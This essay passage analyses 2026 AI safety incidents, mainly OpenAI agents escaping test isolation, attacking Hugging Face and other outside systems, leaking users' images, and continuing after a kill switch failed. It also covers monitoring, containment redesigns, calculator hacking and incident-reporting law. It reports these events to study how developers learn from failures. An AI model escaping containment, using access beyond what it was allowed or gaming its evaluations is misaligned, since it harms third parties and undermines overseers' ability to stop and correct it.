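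When the Franklin Institute burst boilers in a quarry, the experimenters could protect people by keeping them at a distance. A test of an AI system's hacking ability is much harder to isolate, because the system may search for a way out of the test environment, and a network can connect it to computers around the world.

The July failure was recoverable. OpenAI shut the attack down and later called the incident a "warning shot". But OpenAI took a long time to notice the attack. An internal service that the agents were misusing broke down on July 4, and the company began to treat this as a security incident the next day. Kahn dates its discovery of the attack on Hugging Face to July 20. If these dates are right, the discovery came about two weeks after the first clear sign.

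OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and had kept its largest planned training run on hold. It did so partly because of the July incident and partly because its next model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this two weeks later. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

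On September 20 another model in training reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. Monitors detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI had told staff in August to pause the activity after its most serious alerts unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. In two months the company had cut the time to notice a failure from about two weeks to 15 minutes, but it had not learned to stop a model quickly, and the isolation had failed again.

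OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes what the company changed. Researchers now train its most capable models in isolated environments without a live internet connection, and teams of the company's own models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the gaps. Any model that does get online triggers an automatic pause and an alert to the security team. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people need to decide to give it. If Control Room itself breaks down, the most capable models' output also stops, much as Westinghouse's automatic brake stopped a train whose cars had separated.

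A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The table follows 日本時事新聞's summary.

| Stage | Use | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organizations | Alignment, automatic filters, investigation of misuse afterward |

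OpenAI writes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage. It also isolates models, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach. Once employees start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's own code, so isolation no longer protects anyone. Much then depends on whether safety reviewers can tell that a model is ready. Nuclear regulators similarly stopped relying on containment buildings alone.

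### Who pays for a failure

Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the July attack. Kahn reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In others, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Much of the harm fell on outsiders, as it did when fruit growers left arsenic on apples.

Precautions, by contrast, cost the developer money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival without such monitoring could get about 1.2 times as much work from the same budget. OpenAI has also delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its safety standards. The incidents brought bad publicity and legal trouble, which gave the company reason to accept these costs. In November California sued it over at least 80 incidents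 in which agents had left their test environments, and asked a court to order better safeguards.

In 1908, Congress made workers' deaths more expensive for railroads by limiting the companies' defenses in court. As of early December 2026, it had passed nothing similar for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by Transformer, describes three major proposals. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face closely fits that description. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim would generally have to show that the developer had been careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the developer's systems.

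Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That check would have come too late for the July incident.

### Who hears about it

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers theft of a model or loss of control over it if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports a similar threshold in OpenAI's policy for complying with such laws.

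The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception significantly increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could disagree about whether the July incident met these conditions.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

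Both laws deal mainly with harm that has already happened, whereas aviation's most useful reports often concern near misses. California's reports are also confidential, so a rival may learn that something went wrong without learning what to fix. Only an anonymized summary is due each year from 2027.

News of less serious failures therefore depends largely on what companies volunteer. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders, decides disputed cases. Outsiders have already found events that the company had not announced. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that a group of its agents had taken over a page on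 a German wiki. Kahn reports that the research organization Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions security incidents involving Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. In Meta's case, an independent testing company had set up a test incorrectly, and the model hacked an outside system. The three companies may have had the same problem at about the same time because their models had become similarly capable, but it would be hard to argue that they were learning promptly from one another.

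Lessons are even less likely to reach people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI now combines four kinds of protection: alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. Only alignment is part of the model. Someone who downloads a model would have to add the other three themselves, and the developer cannot make them do it.

### Causes and fixes

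Investigators of the July incident had to explain both why the models tried to leave and why they were able to. It helps to treat these as separate questions, because a company can strengthen the barriers around a model before it understands why the model tests them. Road-safety researchers made progress in a similar way when they separated the cause of a crash from the cause of the injuries.

OpenAI has explained how its models escaped much more specifically than why they tried to. After the September incident, it identified a gap in its network restrictions and added two independent barriers. Its most useful finding about the models' behavior is that they lose track of instructions during long runs. That probably explains some of the unauthorized actions, but not why a model would work hard to get past an obstacle it had noticed. OpenAI describes this as persistence, which also makes the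 model useful for hard problems. Engineers could thicken a boiler plate without making the engine worse at its job, but training a model to give up at the right moment, and only then, is likely to be harder.

Outside investigators should help with attribution, as they did on the railroads. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, published their own reports on the July incident. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire would examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work on site under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. They have better access to the evidence than most outsiders, but unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, they need the company's permission to be there.

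It is more doubtful that fixes carry over to new situations. OpenAI had already seen a persistent model act outside its restrictions while employees were using it, and had built a monitor in response. But before July, the company mainly monitored employees' use and training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities, and did not monitor every test in which a model used tools. The earlier failure was probably a precursor of the attack on Hugging Face, since the two shared an important part of their cause. OpenAI had recognized that failure but had not applied the lesson everywhere it mattered. Much the same happened after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

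The August measures did not prevent the September escape, but that escape was far smaller than the one in July, and the company caught it sooner. This is some evidence that the measures helped.

Earlier models had given up at obstacles, so their good behavior was weak evidence of how a successor that kept trying would behave. Known faults could also persist from one model to the next. OpenAI had identified calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it was more common than any other misaligned behavior in the study, and it was still occurring in GPT-5.4.

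OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. That explanation is in tension with the company's 2025 argument that progress is continuous enough for developers to learn from each model how to make the next one safe.

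### Many copies and fast updates

When a model runs on an AI company's own computers, the company can update or withdraw it for every user at once. American railroads, by contrast, took more than seven years after the 1893 Act to fit automatic couplers to nearly all their cars.

But a fault spreads as widely as a fix, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and a company may run many copies at once. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Suppose an agent does ten tasks a day and fails dangerously in one task out of a million. On average, the first failure would come after about 270 years with one agent, and after ten days with 10,000.

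This helps learning because rare faults show up sooner, but it also leaves less time to learn from milder faults first. Agents that can communicate may also fail together, as hundreds did in July, whereas cars crashed separately.

Fast updates also make evidence from earlier models outdated. A developer that replaces its main model every few months has to restart its count of failure-free use each time.

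### Keeping the strongest models inside

If public use is dangerous, a company could keep its strongest models for its own staff. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that employees at both companies were debating this, and that many no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

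Keeping a model internal does have benefits. Criminals cannot use it without stealing it, and the company can watch every session and withdraw access immediately. For example, OpenAI discovered the long-running model's faults while only a limited number of employees had access.

Anthropic's warning is still right. The July attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and models used by employees can reach the company's code, which models used by outsiders normally cannot. Internal use is also substantial. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that by mid-August its research staff were using agents for 3.1 working days of work for every day of human work. If a company kept its best models to itself, its own use would still create more chances for something to go wrong, while the public, regulators and rival developers would see less of what did.

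It would also lose some of the learning that justified deployment. Von Hippel and Tyre found that most of the faults in the two factory machines they studied were discovered only after the machines were in use, and a company's own engineers are unlikely to use a model in all the ways that hospitals or schools would. This is a reason to give some outside users access gradually, but a weak reason for a general release of a model that the company cannot yet control.

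### Limits by stages

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limit would rise in stages, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it did not say where the first limit should be or what would count as passing the check.

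The proposal would change iterative deployment by applying its steps before release, and to every company that joined. Under the original policy, a company learned from each release and decided for itself when to proceed. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Railroads had a related problem with couplers, which Congress solved by setting one deadline for all of them. A voluntary agreement among AI companies would be weaker, since a company could refuse to join. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

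Stages also need a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th word that actually appears in a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, and a perplexity of 4 if it gives each a probability of one in four. (In practice the units are often parts of words.) Lower perplexity means better prediction, so each stage would have a limit that models could not go below until their developers had shown that the safeguards were good enough.

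Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, which would help regulators anticipate when models will reach a limit. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He included Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

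That last objection seems especially serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more capable of acting alone. Reinforcement learning is also the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in August because its safeguards were not good enough.
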